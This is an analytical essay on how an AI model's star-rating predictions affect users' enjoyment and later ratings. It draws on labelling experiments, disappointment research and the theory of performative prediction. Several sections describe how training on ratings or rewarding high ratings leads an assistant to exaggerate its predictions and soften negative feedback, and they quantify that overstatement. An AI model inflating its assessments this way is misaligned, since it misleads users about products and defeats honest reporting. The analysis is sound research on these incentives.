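Two studies from 2026 tested information that shoppers read on packaging. For *Label Information About Fermentation Processing Affects Consumers' Sensory and Hedonic Judgements*, Carvalho, de Sousa and Nadaleti (2026) served the same coffee three times to 180 regular drinkers of speciality coffee in São Paulo, who thought they were trying three different coffees. One bag had no information about processing, another had the word "fermentation", and the third had "carbonic maceration", a newer method that few coffee drinkers could describe. Participants looked at each bag, rated what they expected from 0 to 10, then drank the coffee and rated it again.

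| Label | Expected liking | Liking after tasting | Expected acidity | Acidity after tasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No processing information | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| "Fermentation" | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| "Carbonic maceration" | 7.1 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

The study had no blind condition, but comparing two labels can still give an estimate of the assimilation ratio, which is the shift in liking as a share of the gap between expected and blind liking. If this ratio is the same for both labels, the blind score cancels out, and the ratio equals the difference in informed liking divided by the difference in expected liking. Compared with the plain bag, the word "fermentation" lowered expected liking by 1.4 points and informed liking by 0.6, a ratio of about 0.43. For acidity the ratio was about 0.57.

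People had just written down their expectations, so they might have repeated them to be consistent. If so, the term "carbonic maceration" should have had an effect similar to that of "fermentation". It raised expected acidity by 1.8 points, but people then rated the coffee only 0.3 points more acidic than coffee from the plain bag, which was not a significant difference. It also lowered expected liking without lowering actual liking. A wish to be consistent therefore does not explain why "fermentation" had a lasting effect.

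Corsetti, Bailetti and colleagues (2026), in *From By‐Products to Flavored Oils*, asked 70 people to taste basil-flavoured olive oil and grape seed oil. They then told the tasters about the oils' ingredients and antioxidant content and served the same oils again without saying so. Liking for the flavour rose 15% for the olive oil and 20% for the grape seed oil. Overall liking rose 12% and 14%, but these increases were not statistically significant. The share of people who would buy the oil again rose from 46% to 64% for the olive oil and from 29% to 46% for the grape seed oil.

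The informed tasting always came after the blind one, and no group tasted the oils twice without information, so some of the increase could have come from tasters getting used to an unusual flavour. This makes the study weaker evidence than the coffee experiment, which varied the order.

### Combining belief with sensation

Carvalho and colleagues explain such results with *predictive processing*, a theory in which perception combines what the brain expects with signals from the senses. When a sip of wine gives an unclear signal, expectation has more influence on how it tastes.

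A simple version of this idea treats the experience as a weighted average:

felt liking = *w* × expectation + (1 − *w*) × sensation

The weight *w* depends on how uncertain each part is. In the standard statistical treatment, it equals the variance of the sensation divided by the sum of the variances of the sensation and the expectation, where a larger variance means more uncertainty. If blind liking reflects sensation alone, *w* is the assimilation ratio. (Blind tasters do have some expectations, such as what red wine generally tastes like, so this is a simplification.)

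Suppose the wine by itself gives the user a sensation worth 3.5 stars, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the assistant's prediction leads the user to expect 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Then *w* is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.2, and the user's enjoyment is 3.7 stars. If the wine is harder to judge and the sensation also has a standard deviation of 1, *w* rises to 0.5 and enjoyment to 4.0. Greater trust in the assistant also raises *w*, because it makes the expectation more certain. An assistant that has often been right would therefore have more influence over what its user enjoys.

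A weighted average always lies between the expectation and the sensation, so this version cannot produce contrast. Carvalho and colleagues describe a fuller version in which a large enough mismatch pushes liking away from the expectation.

On this account, information should have the most effect on qualities that people sense poorly. The Basel tasting fits this prediction. Without prices, visitors consistently rated the more expensive wines as more intense, so they could sense intensity clearly, but they did not reliably prefer any of the wines. False prices changed how pleasant visitors found the cheap wine but had no effect on perceived intensity.

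New information should also have less effect on how people experience familiar products. Someone who has drunk hundreds of cups of a particular coffee knows how to interpret the taste and has a firm expectation, which a label will barely change. A person trying it for the first time has little besides the label to rely on. Assistants often recommend things their users have never tried, so they would tend to make predictions where predictions have the most influence.

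The evidence on familiarity is thin. Corsetti and colleagues point out that the information helped grape seed oil more than olive oil, and that 77% of their participants were unfamiliar with grape seed oil. But the percentage increases exaggerate the difference, because grape seed oil started from a lower score. On the nine-point scale, overall liking rose by nearly the same amount for both, about 0.64 points for olive oil and 0.67 for grape seed oil.

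A vague label should also have less effect than a clear one, because it produces a less certain expectation. This could explain why "fermentation" made the coffee taste more acidic and "carbonic maceration" did not. Carvalho and colleagues add that an unfamiliar term may make people curious, and so more tolerant of a surprise.

The effect of expertise is harder to explain. If experienced tasters sense wine more precisely, information should affect them less. But in two of Masset and Raub's experiments, students who considered themselves good tasters seemed to change their ratings more than the others did. They may have had firmer beliefs about what a high score or a famous bottle implies, which would also increase *w*. Or they may have wanted to look knowledgeable, as Masset and Raub suggest, in which case only their ratings changed, not their experience of the wine.

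The clearest limit on the theory comes from Rramani, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition claims influence expectations about food attributes*. They gave 39 people chocolate and vanilla milk drinks in a brain scanner. Each person took 24 sips of drinks labelled "protein-rich" and 24 sips of the same drinks without the label. Before tasting, participants expected protein-rich drinks to be 0.83 points less pleasant than ordinary ones on a nine-point scale. When they drank them, the label lowered their pleasantness ratings by only 0.03 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.16 to a rise of 0.09.

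This is more informative than a result that merely fails to reach significance. If the assimilation ratio had been 0.22, as in the beetroot study, pleasantness would have fallen by about 0.18 points, just outside the range. The data therefore suggest that little or none of the expectation carried over.

Rramani and colleagues had found the same result in an earlier experiment, in which 110 people tried just two drinks, each with and without a nutrition claim. People expected a drink labelled "protein-rich" or "fat-reduced" to be less pleasant, but did not find it less pleasant when they tasted it. This makes it less likely that repetition explains the absence of an effect, with expectations losing their influence after the first few sips.

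The predictive account can explain this result. All the participants liked flavoured milk, so they knew roughly how it should taste, and a nutrition claim says little about flavour. Rramani and colleagues suggest that the expectations were weak or that people revised them once they could taste the drink properly. In the larger experiment, the claims did change how healthy people thought the drinks were, even after they had tasted them. People can't taste how healthy a drink is, so tasting it gave them little evidence against the claim. But the predictive account can explain both an effect and its absence, so testing it requires a way to tell in advance how uncertain a sensation will be, and none of these studies measured that.

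A deeper problem with using the formula as evidence that experiences change is that it also describes a taster whose experience stays the same but who is trying to work out how good the wine is. If the taster's impression is hazy, it is sensible to give some weight to a trustworthy score, and more weight the hazier the impression. The television viewers, who seemed to discount a tentative prediction, may have been doing the same. But a taster who is only estimating quality could use a critic's score whether it came before or after the sip, and Siegrist and Cousin detected an effect only when it came before.

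## The view that high predictions lead to disappointment

The recommender researchers and the sensory scientists disagree about what a high prediction changes, but both generally expect it to raise the rating that follows. Researchers who study consumer satisfaction have long warned that it can lower the rating instead. If high predictions usually lower ratings, inflating them is self-defeating, and an assistant's developers have a commercial reason to keep its predictions honest.

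### What happens when an item falls short

In *expectation-disconfirmation theory*, people compare what they got with what they expected, and the difference (the disconfirmation) affects how satisfied they are. Encyclopedia.pub gives the model's main causes of satisfaction as expectations, perceived performance and disconfirmation. A bare version of the comparison is:

satisfaction = performance + *d* × (performance − expectation)

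Here *d* is how much the comparison matters to the user. If *d* is 0.3, a wine worth 3.5 stars gets 3.2 from a user who expected 4.5, and 3.8 from a user who expected 2.5. Exaggerating a prediction therefore always lowers satisfaction.

In the *assimilation-contrast model*, an expectation can either pull people's judgement towards it or push it away. Carl Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Muzafer Sherif developed the model in 1957 to explain how people react to opinions that differ from their own. Applied to products, it holds that people judge a product as closer to their expectations than it is when the mismatch is small or unnoticed, and as further from them when the mismatch is large and obvious. Anderson (1973) reported an early result that fits the model in *Consumer Dissatisfaction*, finding that too wide a gap between high expectations and actual performance may produce a worse evaluation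 than a somewhat smaller gap.

The table applies both theories to a wine that the user would give 3.5 stars blind, if the user expects exactly what the assistant predicts and *d* is 0.3. In the assimilation-contrast column, the rating moves towards the expectation by 30% of the gap if the gap is less than a star, and away from it by the same percentage if the gap is larger. These values are invented.

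| Prediction | Gap from blind liking | Rating under disconfirmation alone | Rating under assimilation-contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (cautious) | −0.5 | 3.65 | 3.35 |
| 3.5 (accurate) | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 4.0 (modest exaggeration) | +0.5 | 3.35 | 3.65 |
| 5.0 (extravagant) | +1.5 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

Both theories imply that an extravagant prediction lowers the rating. But under disconfirmation alone, the assistant gets the best rating by promising too little, while under assimilation-contrast it does so by exaggerating slightly.

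A user can be disappointed without a contrast effect, which would push their rating below what they would have given blind. Someone who expects 4.5 stars from this wine and gives it 3.8 is disappointed, but has still rated it higher than they would have blind. Many studies in this field measure only the drop from expectation, which appears whenever a product falls short of its label.

### Salmon ice cream and other mislabelled foods

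The best-known laboratory case involves a frozen dish of smoked salmon. Yeomans, Chambers and colleagues, in *The role of expectancy in sensory and hedonic evaluation* (2008), served it under different names in three experiments. People who thought they were eating ice cream strongly disliked it, while people who thought it was a frozen savoury mousse found it acceptable. The name "ice cream" also made it taste saltier and more savoury. In the second experiment, people given an uninformative label also found the dish acceptable. The third confirmed that the name "ice cream" had led people to expect something sweet and fruity, an expectation the dish's appearance supported.

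The uninformative label makes this good evidence of contrast, because it shows that the sweet name made people like the dish less. A comparison of only the sweet and savoury names could not have ruled out that the savoury name improved the dish and the sweet name did nothing. Comparing the sweet name with the uninformative label is close to comparing informed liking with blind liking.

Vanek, Zhuang and Larsen (2026), in *Hedonic contrast under misleading labels*, repeated the salmon test with 40 Mandarin-speaking adults in Auckland. Participants read a label, rated how pleasant they expected the food to be from 1 to 9, then swallowed a teaspoonful and rated it again. The pleasantness rating fell from 7.42 to 3.58 with the ice cream label, and from 4.65 to 3.65 with the savoury mousse label.

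Vanek and colleagues report this as a replication, and their experiment did reproduce the disappointment, with a much steeper drop under the ice cream label. But it did not reproduce the lower liking or stronger saltiness that Yeomans and colleagues had found. People liked the dish almost equally under both names, and its saltiness averaged 6.20 under the ice cream label and 6.75 under the other.

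The main part of the study used ten other foods, five savoury and five sweet. Each participant tasted four under an accurate label, four under a misleading one and two under an uninformative one such as "Food item 66". The misleading labels presented, for example, tuna yoghurt as strawberry yoghurt and mango rice as curry rice. The researchers rotated the labels so that each food appeared equally often under a given type of label across participants.

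| Foods | Label | Expected pleasantness | Pleasantness after tasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoury | Accurate | 3.43 | 2.95 |
| Savoury | Uninformative | 4.78 | 2.95 |
| Savoury | Misleading | 6.71 | 2.51 |
| Sweet | Accurate | 5.14 | 4.34 |
| Sweet | Uninformative | 4.90 | 4.35 |
| Sweet | Misleading | 6.66 | 4.10 |

Misleading labels produced the lowest ratings in both groups, but the differences after tasting were not statistically significant. If the uninformative label stands in for a blind tasting, the assimilation ratio was about −0.12 for the savoury foods and −0.11 for the sweet ones. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the misleading label could have lowered ratings of the savoury foods by up to about 1.3 points or raised them by up to about 0.4, compared with the uninformative label. A ratio of 0.22, as in the beetroot study, would have meant a rise of 0.8. The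 data therefore suggest that a very large gap removes most of the benefit of a high expectation, but they don't establish that it makes people like the food less than they would with no expectation.

The study's design may have made the mismatches less surprising, because the researchers had told participants that the foods might taste unusual, and participants who had just tasted fish in a strawberry yoghurt had reason to doubt the next label. Vanek and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found contrast in both directions. Calling a bitter breath freshener "Japanese candy" made it more unpleasant, and calling a pleasant fruit drink "cough syrup flavouring" made it more pleasant.

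An accurate warning about an odd ingredient can prevent disappointment. In *Effect of Informed Conditions on Sensory Expectations and Actual Perceptions*, tasters ate chocolate brownies containing cricket protein. Those told that the brownies had no cricket protein rated them well below their expectations on every sensory attribute. When tasters knew about the cricket protein, their ratings did not differ significantly from their expectations.

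### Films after an Oscar nomination

Assistants rarely misstate what an item is, but they more often praise a decent item too highly. An award nomination similarly raises people's expectations of a film. In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Rossi and Schleef used MovieLens data to compare films' ratings before and after they received Academy Award nominations between 1995 and 2019. Films suit this test because a nomination changes neither the film nor the ticket price, as Rossi (2021) explained in an earlier version of the paper.

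The 427 nominated films averaged 3.841 stars before their nominations and 3.697 afterwards, according to HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026). Rossi and Schleef report no such decline for films without a nomination, which averaged 3.182 and then 3.213 stars over the equivalent period.

A nomination also attracts people who would not otherwise have chosen the film, and they may like it less because their tastes differ. To separate this from disappointment, Rossi and Schleef trained an algorithm on users' ratings from before the nominations and matched users with similar tastes. Those who rated a film after its nomination still rated it significantly lower than similar users who had rated it earlier. The effect was more than 7% of the original rating gap between nominated and other films, and was strongest among users who had rated few films.

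Seven per cent of that gap is about 0.05 stars. HEC Paris says the nominations lowered ratings by 0.144 stars, but that is the raw difference between the two averages, which includes the effect of the change in audience.

Some of the 0.05 may also reflect who watches early. Two people can share the same general tastes while one of them is much keener to see a particular film, and the keener one will probably see it first. Rossi and Schleef analysed what users wrote about the films and concluded that disappointment explained the decline better than lack of interest, worse viewing conditions or snobbery about popular films. Their evidence makes a small disappointment effect plausible. (It also concerns ratings, so the later viewers may have enjoyed the film just as much and marked it against a higher standard.)

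*The Paradox of Publicity* (Kovacs and Sharkey, 2014) compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 books and similarly found that a rise in a book's status led readers to judge its quality less favourably.

### AI summaries of hotel reviews

A closer parallel to an assistant's prediction comes from Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency that began showing AI-written summaries of guests' reviews for selected hotels in late 2023. It introduced the summaries at different times in different cities. *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of the change by Yujie Wang and colleagues, published in the August 2026 issue of *Tourism Management*. The researchers took reviews from five cities and compared how ratings changed in cities that already had the summaries and, over the same period, in cities that did not yet have them.

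After the summaries appeared, guests' average ratings were lower and more spread out. In a separate randomized experiment, people who read positively slanted AI summaries expected more of their trip, though the summaries had little effect on their expectations of objective features such as distance. Wang and colleagues concluded that the summaries had left guests less satisfied with their booking decisions.

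Comparing the cities controls for anything that affected them all alike, such as the holiday season. The comparison measures the effect of the summaries on ratings if ratings in the cities would otherwise have moved in parallel. With only five cities, a local event, such as a trade fair that filled the hotels, could make that assumption false.

Even if the summaries did lower the ratings, we can't tell why from the rollout. Guests may have expected more and felt let down, or they may have chosen hotels that suited their needs less well. Nordqvist gives the example of a light sleeper, who needs to see complaints about noise even if most guests praised the location. A summary that omits those complaints can lead the guest to book a noisy hotel, where they will sleep badly whatever they expected. In the terms used for the wine, the summary has lowered selection value by producing a bad match.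 Bad matches would also make the ratings more spread out.

Or the summaries may have changed who wrote reviews. Earlier research cited in *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026) found that people are more likely to post a review when the quality they experience differs more from what they expected. If summaries widen that gap for some guests, disappointed guests will make up a larger share of reviewers. This kind of selection can have large effects. At four large retailers, ratings that customers gave after an email prompt were up to half a star higher than unprompted ratings. Half a star is ten times the estimated disappointment from an Oscar nomination.

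The randomized experiment supports only one step of the disappointment explanation, that slanted summaries raise expectations. It did not follow people through a stay to see whether higher expectations reduced their satisfaction. It also used summaries with a known slant, whereas the rollout used whatever summaries Ctrip displayed. Real summaries may have the same slant. *Soft Deception by Design*, a study of 905 American hotels on TripAdvisor, proposes that training language models to be helpful and engaging may lead them to soften negative feedback. It hypothesizes that this bias is strongest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews. Platforms differ, though, and Booking.com told PhocusWire that its summaries include both positive and negative themes.

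The decline in ratings may not extend to other products. In *Amplifying or Muting*, Sun and Tong (2026) applied a similar method to women's sweaters on Amazon and found that AI summaries had no significant effect on ratings.

### When does disappointment outweigh the lift?

The disappointment view is generally wrong. A meta-analysis in the doctoral dissertation *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth* found that consumers' satisfaction ratings shift towards their expectations, although perceived performance matters most. Recommender experiments show the same effect. When Adomavicius and colleagues raised predictions for jokes and television shows by 1.5 stars, average ratings went up. The useful question is therefore when the effect reverses.

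The size of the gap matters, but nobody has found the point at which it starts to cause disappointment. An increase of 1.5 stars is 38% of the distance from the bottom of a five-star scale to the top. For the savoury foods with misleading labels, expected pleasantness was 3.8 points higher than pleasantness under the uninformative label, which is 47% of the distance on a nine-point scale. We can't conclude that the threshold lies between 38% and 47%, because people don't necessarily believe all of an inflated prediction. Adding 1.5 stars to a prediction may have raised their expectations by much less than 1.5 stars.

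The mismatch also has to be noticeable. People readily notice salt in a dessert, but few can tell whether a red wine deserves 3.5 stars or 4.5, so a high expectation can more easily influence their judgment of the wine. Specific promises are therefore riskier than general praise. If an assistant says a hotel room is quiet and the guest lies awake listening to traffic, the guest knows the prediction was wrong, whereas "You will love this hotel" is harder to disprove.

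A user who trusts the assistant will expect more after hearing high praise, which widens the gap. But in the weighted-average model, the same user also gives the expectation more weight, which favours assimilation. We can't tell from the model which effect is stronger, and none of these experiments varied trust while also creating a large gap.

Distrust partly protects people from disappointment. Kopalle and Lehmann (1995), in *The Effects of Advertised and Observed Quality*, ran two computer-controlled shopping experiments and found that shoppers' expectations did not change in proportion to the gap between an advertised claim and what they already expected. Shoppers discounted good news and accepted bad news more readily, and observed quality influenced them more than advertised quality. A user who has learned to discount an assistant's praise won't be very disappointed when it turns out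 to be too generous, but the praise will no longer help them choose.

High predictions can also turn out too high when no one has exaggerated them, as the five-star predictions on MovieLens did. Even a system that displayed those predictions in good faith would have given many users a worse experience than it predicted.

### Does the risk of disappointment keep an assistant honest?

A seller who exaggerates gains customers now and may lose them later. *Setting Quality Expectations When Entering a Market* (Kopalle and Lehmann, 2006) models this over two periods. Advertising higher quality persuades more people to try the product but also raises their expectations. The gap between expected and actual quality then determines how satisfied they are, and so how many buy again. The paper identifies conditions under which the company does best by overstating quality.

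Whether an accurate prediction earns a developer more than an extravagant one depends on how much users buy later. Suppose 100 users ask an assistant about a wine, and its developer earns a commission on every bottle. After an accurate prediction, 30 buy it and 18 of those keep using the assistant. After an extravagant one, 60 buy it and 12 of those keep using the assistant. If each person who stays buys *k* more bottles through the assistant, the accurate prediction leads to 30 + 18*k* sales and the extravagant one to 60 + 12*k*. The accurate prediction earns more only if *k* is greater than 5. A service that people use every week could easily make more than five further sales to each user, but one that they use for an annual holiday might not.

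Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found that AI review summaries helped drive hotel sales, particularly when the summaries added something the human reviews did not. They did not find that exaggeration caused the increase, and consumers preferred objective summaries. Still, a platform sees orders rise immediately, before any loss of trust appears.

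Disappointment can deter an assistant from making overly high predictions only if users also remember it and blame the assistant. In *The influence of recent tasting experience on expected liking*, a disappointing taste still reduced how much people expected to like a food a week later if they rarely ate it, but not if they ate it often. This suggests people learn from a bad experience with something new, which is what assistants often recommend. But they learned about the food, so a user disappointed by a bottle of wine may avoid that grape in future and still trust the assistant that praised it.

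Training can weaken the penalty further. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *RLHS* (2025) points out that users typically rate a chatbot's purchase advice during the conversation, before they know how the purchase turned out. Training then rewards replies that raise the user's hopes, and the ratings don't reflect any later disappointment. The paper proposes collecting the rating after the user, or a simulated user, has seen the outcome.

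In the wine example, later ratings would reveal the extravagant prediction, because the user gives 3.05 instead of 3.5. If the assimilation-contrast model is right, the ratings would not reveal the modest exaggeration, because the user who expected 4 stars gives 3.65. An assistant trained on that feedback would learn to overstate by about as much as its users will accept. If disconfirmation alone is right, the same training would favour a cautious prediction of 3 over an accurate 3.5, which could put users off wines they would have enjoyed.

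## The view that a prediction must be judged by what it causes

Whether training on ratings teaches an assistant to exaggerate or to be cautious depends on how users respond to its predictions. If developers know that response, they can use the theory of performative prediction to work out which predictions will look accurate, which will persist after retraining, and which a system will make if it is rewarded for accuracy or high ratings. The theory applies whether a prediction changes enjoyment or only the rating. Under the theory, developers should score each prediction on the outcome it would cause, not on outcomes collected while people were seeing something else.

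Economists studied this problem long before computer scientists did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. If predictions and outcomes both range from 0 to 1, a graph can show the outcome that each prediction would cause. A prediction comes true wherever the graph meets the diagonal, where outcome and prediction are equal. The graph cannot start below the diagonal or end above it, because outcomes stay between 0 and 1. If the graph has no breaks, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one prediction would come true.

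At least one possible prediction will come true if published, as long as a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump. The same holds for a wine rated from 1 to 5. But we can't tell from this argument how to find that prediction, whether there are several, or whether any of them is worth making.

### Scoring a predictor on its own data

Developers usually choose the predictor with the lowest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed data with a *distribution map*, a rule that gives the data each predictor would produce if people used it. If θ stands for the predictor's settings, D(θ) is the pattern of users, items and ratings that appears once a predictor with those settings is in use. The *performative risk* is the predictor's average loss on that data:

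PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one record, such as a wine's description and the rating it received. The loss is a penalty, often the squared difference between the prediction and the rating. The settings θ appear twice because they determine both the prediction and the data used to test it.

Two kinds of "best" predictor follow from this:

- A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.
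- A predictor is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of all, with each predictor scored on the data its own use would produce.

Developers can check stability by fitting a new predictor to the ratings they already have and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to confirm, because it requires comparing the predictor with every other one on data that nobody has collected.

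Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest performative risk. Each coin is marked +1 or −1. A coin marked +1 lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ, and a coin marked −1 with probability ½ − μ − εθ. Here μ is the coin's natural bias, θ is how far the forecast departs from 50%, and ε is how strongly the forecast influences the coin. Ignoring the forecast's influence gives θ = μ. A stable forecast matches the probability it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, or θ = μ/(1 − ε). For squared error, the performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

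With μ and ε both set to 0.2, the forecasts for a coin marked +1 are:

| Predictor | Forecast chance of heads | Actual chance once the forecast is in use | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal predictor gives an exaggerated forecast, but its error is lower than that of the predictor whose forecast is exactly right. Squared error combines the gap between the forecast and the true chance with the coin's own unpredictability, which is greatest when heads and tails are equally likely. An exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Up to a point, this lowers the error more than the exaggeration raises it.

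### What retraining does to an inflated prediction

Take a user who would give a wine *b* = 3 stars blind, and whose rating *y* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the prediction *p*:

*y* = (1 − *a*)*b* + *ap*

If *a* is 0.3, close to the slope in the joke experiment, this becomes *y* = 2.1 + 0.3*p*. A prediction of 4.5 produces a rating of 3.45. The assistant records an error of 1.05 stars, although the prediction was 1.5 stars above the rating the user would have given without it.

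If the developers retrain the assistant on its ratings, its next predictions are 3.45, 3.14 and 3.04. Under this linear assimilation the inflation fades, as it did for the recommender that overestimated an item by one star. The only prediction that reproduces itself is 3, the blind rating. It is also the optimal one, since the visible error is always 0.7 times the distance between the prediction and 3. The coin behaved differently because the forecast changed how predictable it was. In this formula the prediction moves the rating without making it any more predictable. (If a displayed number also made users agree with one another more, the assistant could again gain accuracy by influencing them.)

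Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down under a general condition involving three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data can move when the predictor's settings change by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β measures how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable predictor, and each round multiplies the distance to that predictor by at most εβ/γ.

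For the squared error of a single predicted rating, β and γ are equal, so the condition is only that displaying an extra star moves the rating by less than one star. The television and joke experiments found average effects of about 0.17 and 0.35 stars, well below this limit. With a limited number of ratings in each round, the predictor ends up near the stable point rather than exactly at it.

Outside those conditions, retraining can fail. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below ½ and 0 when it is ½ or more. No stable prediction exists, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Strong disappointment would have the same effect in the wine example. If the user gives 4 stars after a prediction below 3.5 but only 3 stars after a higher one, an assistant that starts at 3 will move to 4, then back to 3, and be wrong by a full star every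 time. Its most accurate prediction is 3.5, which is still wrong by half a star. Because the outcome jumps at 3.5, the argument from 1954 no longer guarantees a prediction that comes true.

### A stable predictor can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal predictors lie close together when the sensitivity is low, the loss curves sharply, and changes in the data have only a limited effect on the loss. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful. They constructed a case in which retraining converges to the only stable point, which has the highest performative risk of any point.

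A shop can illustrate their abstract example. The manager chooses how strongly to promote a wine, from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Customers' interest *z* equals 0.75θ, and profit is θ*z* − θ²/2, so promotion brings in money in proportion to interest, but each increase in promotion costs more than the last. The loss is the negative of profit. A manager who treats last month's interest as fixed will set θ equal to *z*, because that maximizes profit for a given *z*.

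| Month | Promotion | Interest it causes | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each decision is right given the data behind it but leaves the shop worse off. By the end nobody is interested in the wine, so the data confirm that promoting it is pointless. Miller and colleagues compare stable predictors to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they already believe.

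They also found that this cannot happen if the sensitivity is no more than half the limit for retraining and the data respond to the predictor in a sufficiently regular way. The performative risk is then shaped like a bowl, so developers can reach the optimum by testing small changes and keeping those that help. For a single rating scored by squared error, half the limit is an effect of 0.5 stars per displayed star, and the average effects for jokes and television shows are below it. A quicker method is to estimate the distribution map and then calculate which predictor would do best under it.

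The shop example measures loss in money, not forecasting error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a stable predictor can be the worst one even when only accuracy counts.

### Passing every test and explaining nothing

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, among all the cases given a 70% chance, the event happens 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The stricter standard of *multicalibration* requires the same within many groups of cases, such as older users or red wine drinkers. Perdomo first proves that an algorithm can always learn forecasts that meet this stricter standard after people have reacted to them, however abruptly they react. The algorithm needs roughly as much data as it would if nobody reacted. The only drawback is that the forecaster may have to choose at random between forecasts. This result answers Morgenstern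 more fully than the 1954 argument, which showed that a suitable forecast exists under certain conditions but not how to find it.

Suppose that forecasting a chance *p* that a user will like a wine makes the actual chance *p* + 0.01 if *p* is 50% or less, and *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. Users then follow the forecast almost completely. If a forecaster switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50%, users like the wine 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49% of the time after the second, so the errors cancel out. The forecasts pass every test that does not depend on tiny differences between them.

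The forecaster's average squared error is nevertheless 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce in this setting, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in what users like. Announcing that users will certainly like the wine, or that they certainly won't, would produce an error of only 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that good forecasts must steer outcomes as well as match them. But the example gives as much reason to distrust low error. The calibrated forecaster at least reports an honest 50%, while an assistant can be right 99% of the time by assuring everyone that they will love the wine, or that they will hate it, without knowing anything about wine.

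### When two predictions are both accurate

The same difficulty arises in a simple version of the wine example, where the user gives 3 stars after any prediction below 3.5 and 4 stars otherwise. Perhaps a strong recommendation persuades the user to save the bottle for a good dinner. Predictions of 3 and 4 each match the rating that follows, so both have zero error and are stable and optimal.

Predictions of 3 and 4 would both prove accurate, so developers can't use accuracy to choose between them. Retraining settles on one or the other depending on the assistant's first prediction. An assistant that first predicts 2 will move to 3, one that first predicts 4.5 will move to 4, and each will stay there. Developers who inspected either log would see a perfect record and no sign that the other prediction would have been just as accurate. They would need something other than the error to judge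 which is better for the user.

The linear case probably better describes how people rate something they have just tried, because ratings in the joke experiment rose steadily with the displayed number, without a jump. Thresholds are more plausible where a prediction changes what people do, such as whether they finish a slow film or open a bottle.

### Maximizing ratings instead of accuracy

The theory does not require the loss to measure error. Perdomo notes that a developer can set the loss to −*y*, which rewards high outcomes whether or not the prediction matched them. The table shows what an assistant would then predict if its display runs from 1 to 5 stars.

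| How the user responds | Most accurate prediction | Resulting rating | Prediction with the highest rating | Resulting rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating moves 30% of the way from 3 to the prediction | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 3 stars below a prediction of 3.5, otherwise 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | Anything from 3.5 to 5 | 4 |
| 4 stars below a prediction of 3.5, otherwise 3 | 3.5 | 3 | Anything below 3.5 | 4 |

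Under linear assimilation, an assistant rewarded for ratings always shows the maximum prediction, because its visible error of 1.4 stars doesn't reduce its reward. Retraining no longer corrects the exaggeration, since the assistant isn't rewarded for matching the ratings. If high predictions disappoint the user, as in the bottom row, the assistant makes modest ones instead. In both cases, it has no incentive to report the rating it expects.

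Developers might try to reward both high ratings and accuracy by having the assistant maximize the rating minus λ times the squared error, where λ is the weight on accuracy. If the assistant exaggerates by *d* stars in the linear case, the rating rises by 0.3*d* and the error is 0.7*d*, so the assistant gains 0.3*d* − 0.49λ*d*². This gain is greatest when *d* is about 0.31/λ, so a larger λ reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it. With λ = 1, the assistant predicts 3.31 stars for a wine worth 3.

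In a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak describe two attitudes to such effects, both taken from Khosrowi. On the *appraisal* view, performativity can be valuable and should be used for good ends. On the *mitigation* view, forecasters should model people's responses and adjust their predictions to counteract them. Khosrowi finds both views unsatisfactory, because using predictions to promote good outcomes can undermine the predictions' credibility, while cancelling every effect can lose real benefits.

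### Learning and steering

A platform can get better results by finding out what users like or by changing how they respond. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call these learning and steering. If φ is the predictor now in use and θ is a possible replacement, they split the replacement's performative risk into two parts:

PR(θ) = [loss of θ on φ's data] + [loss of θ on its own data − loss of θ on φ's data]

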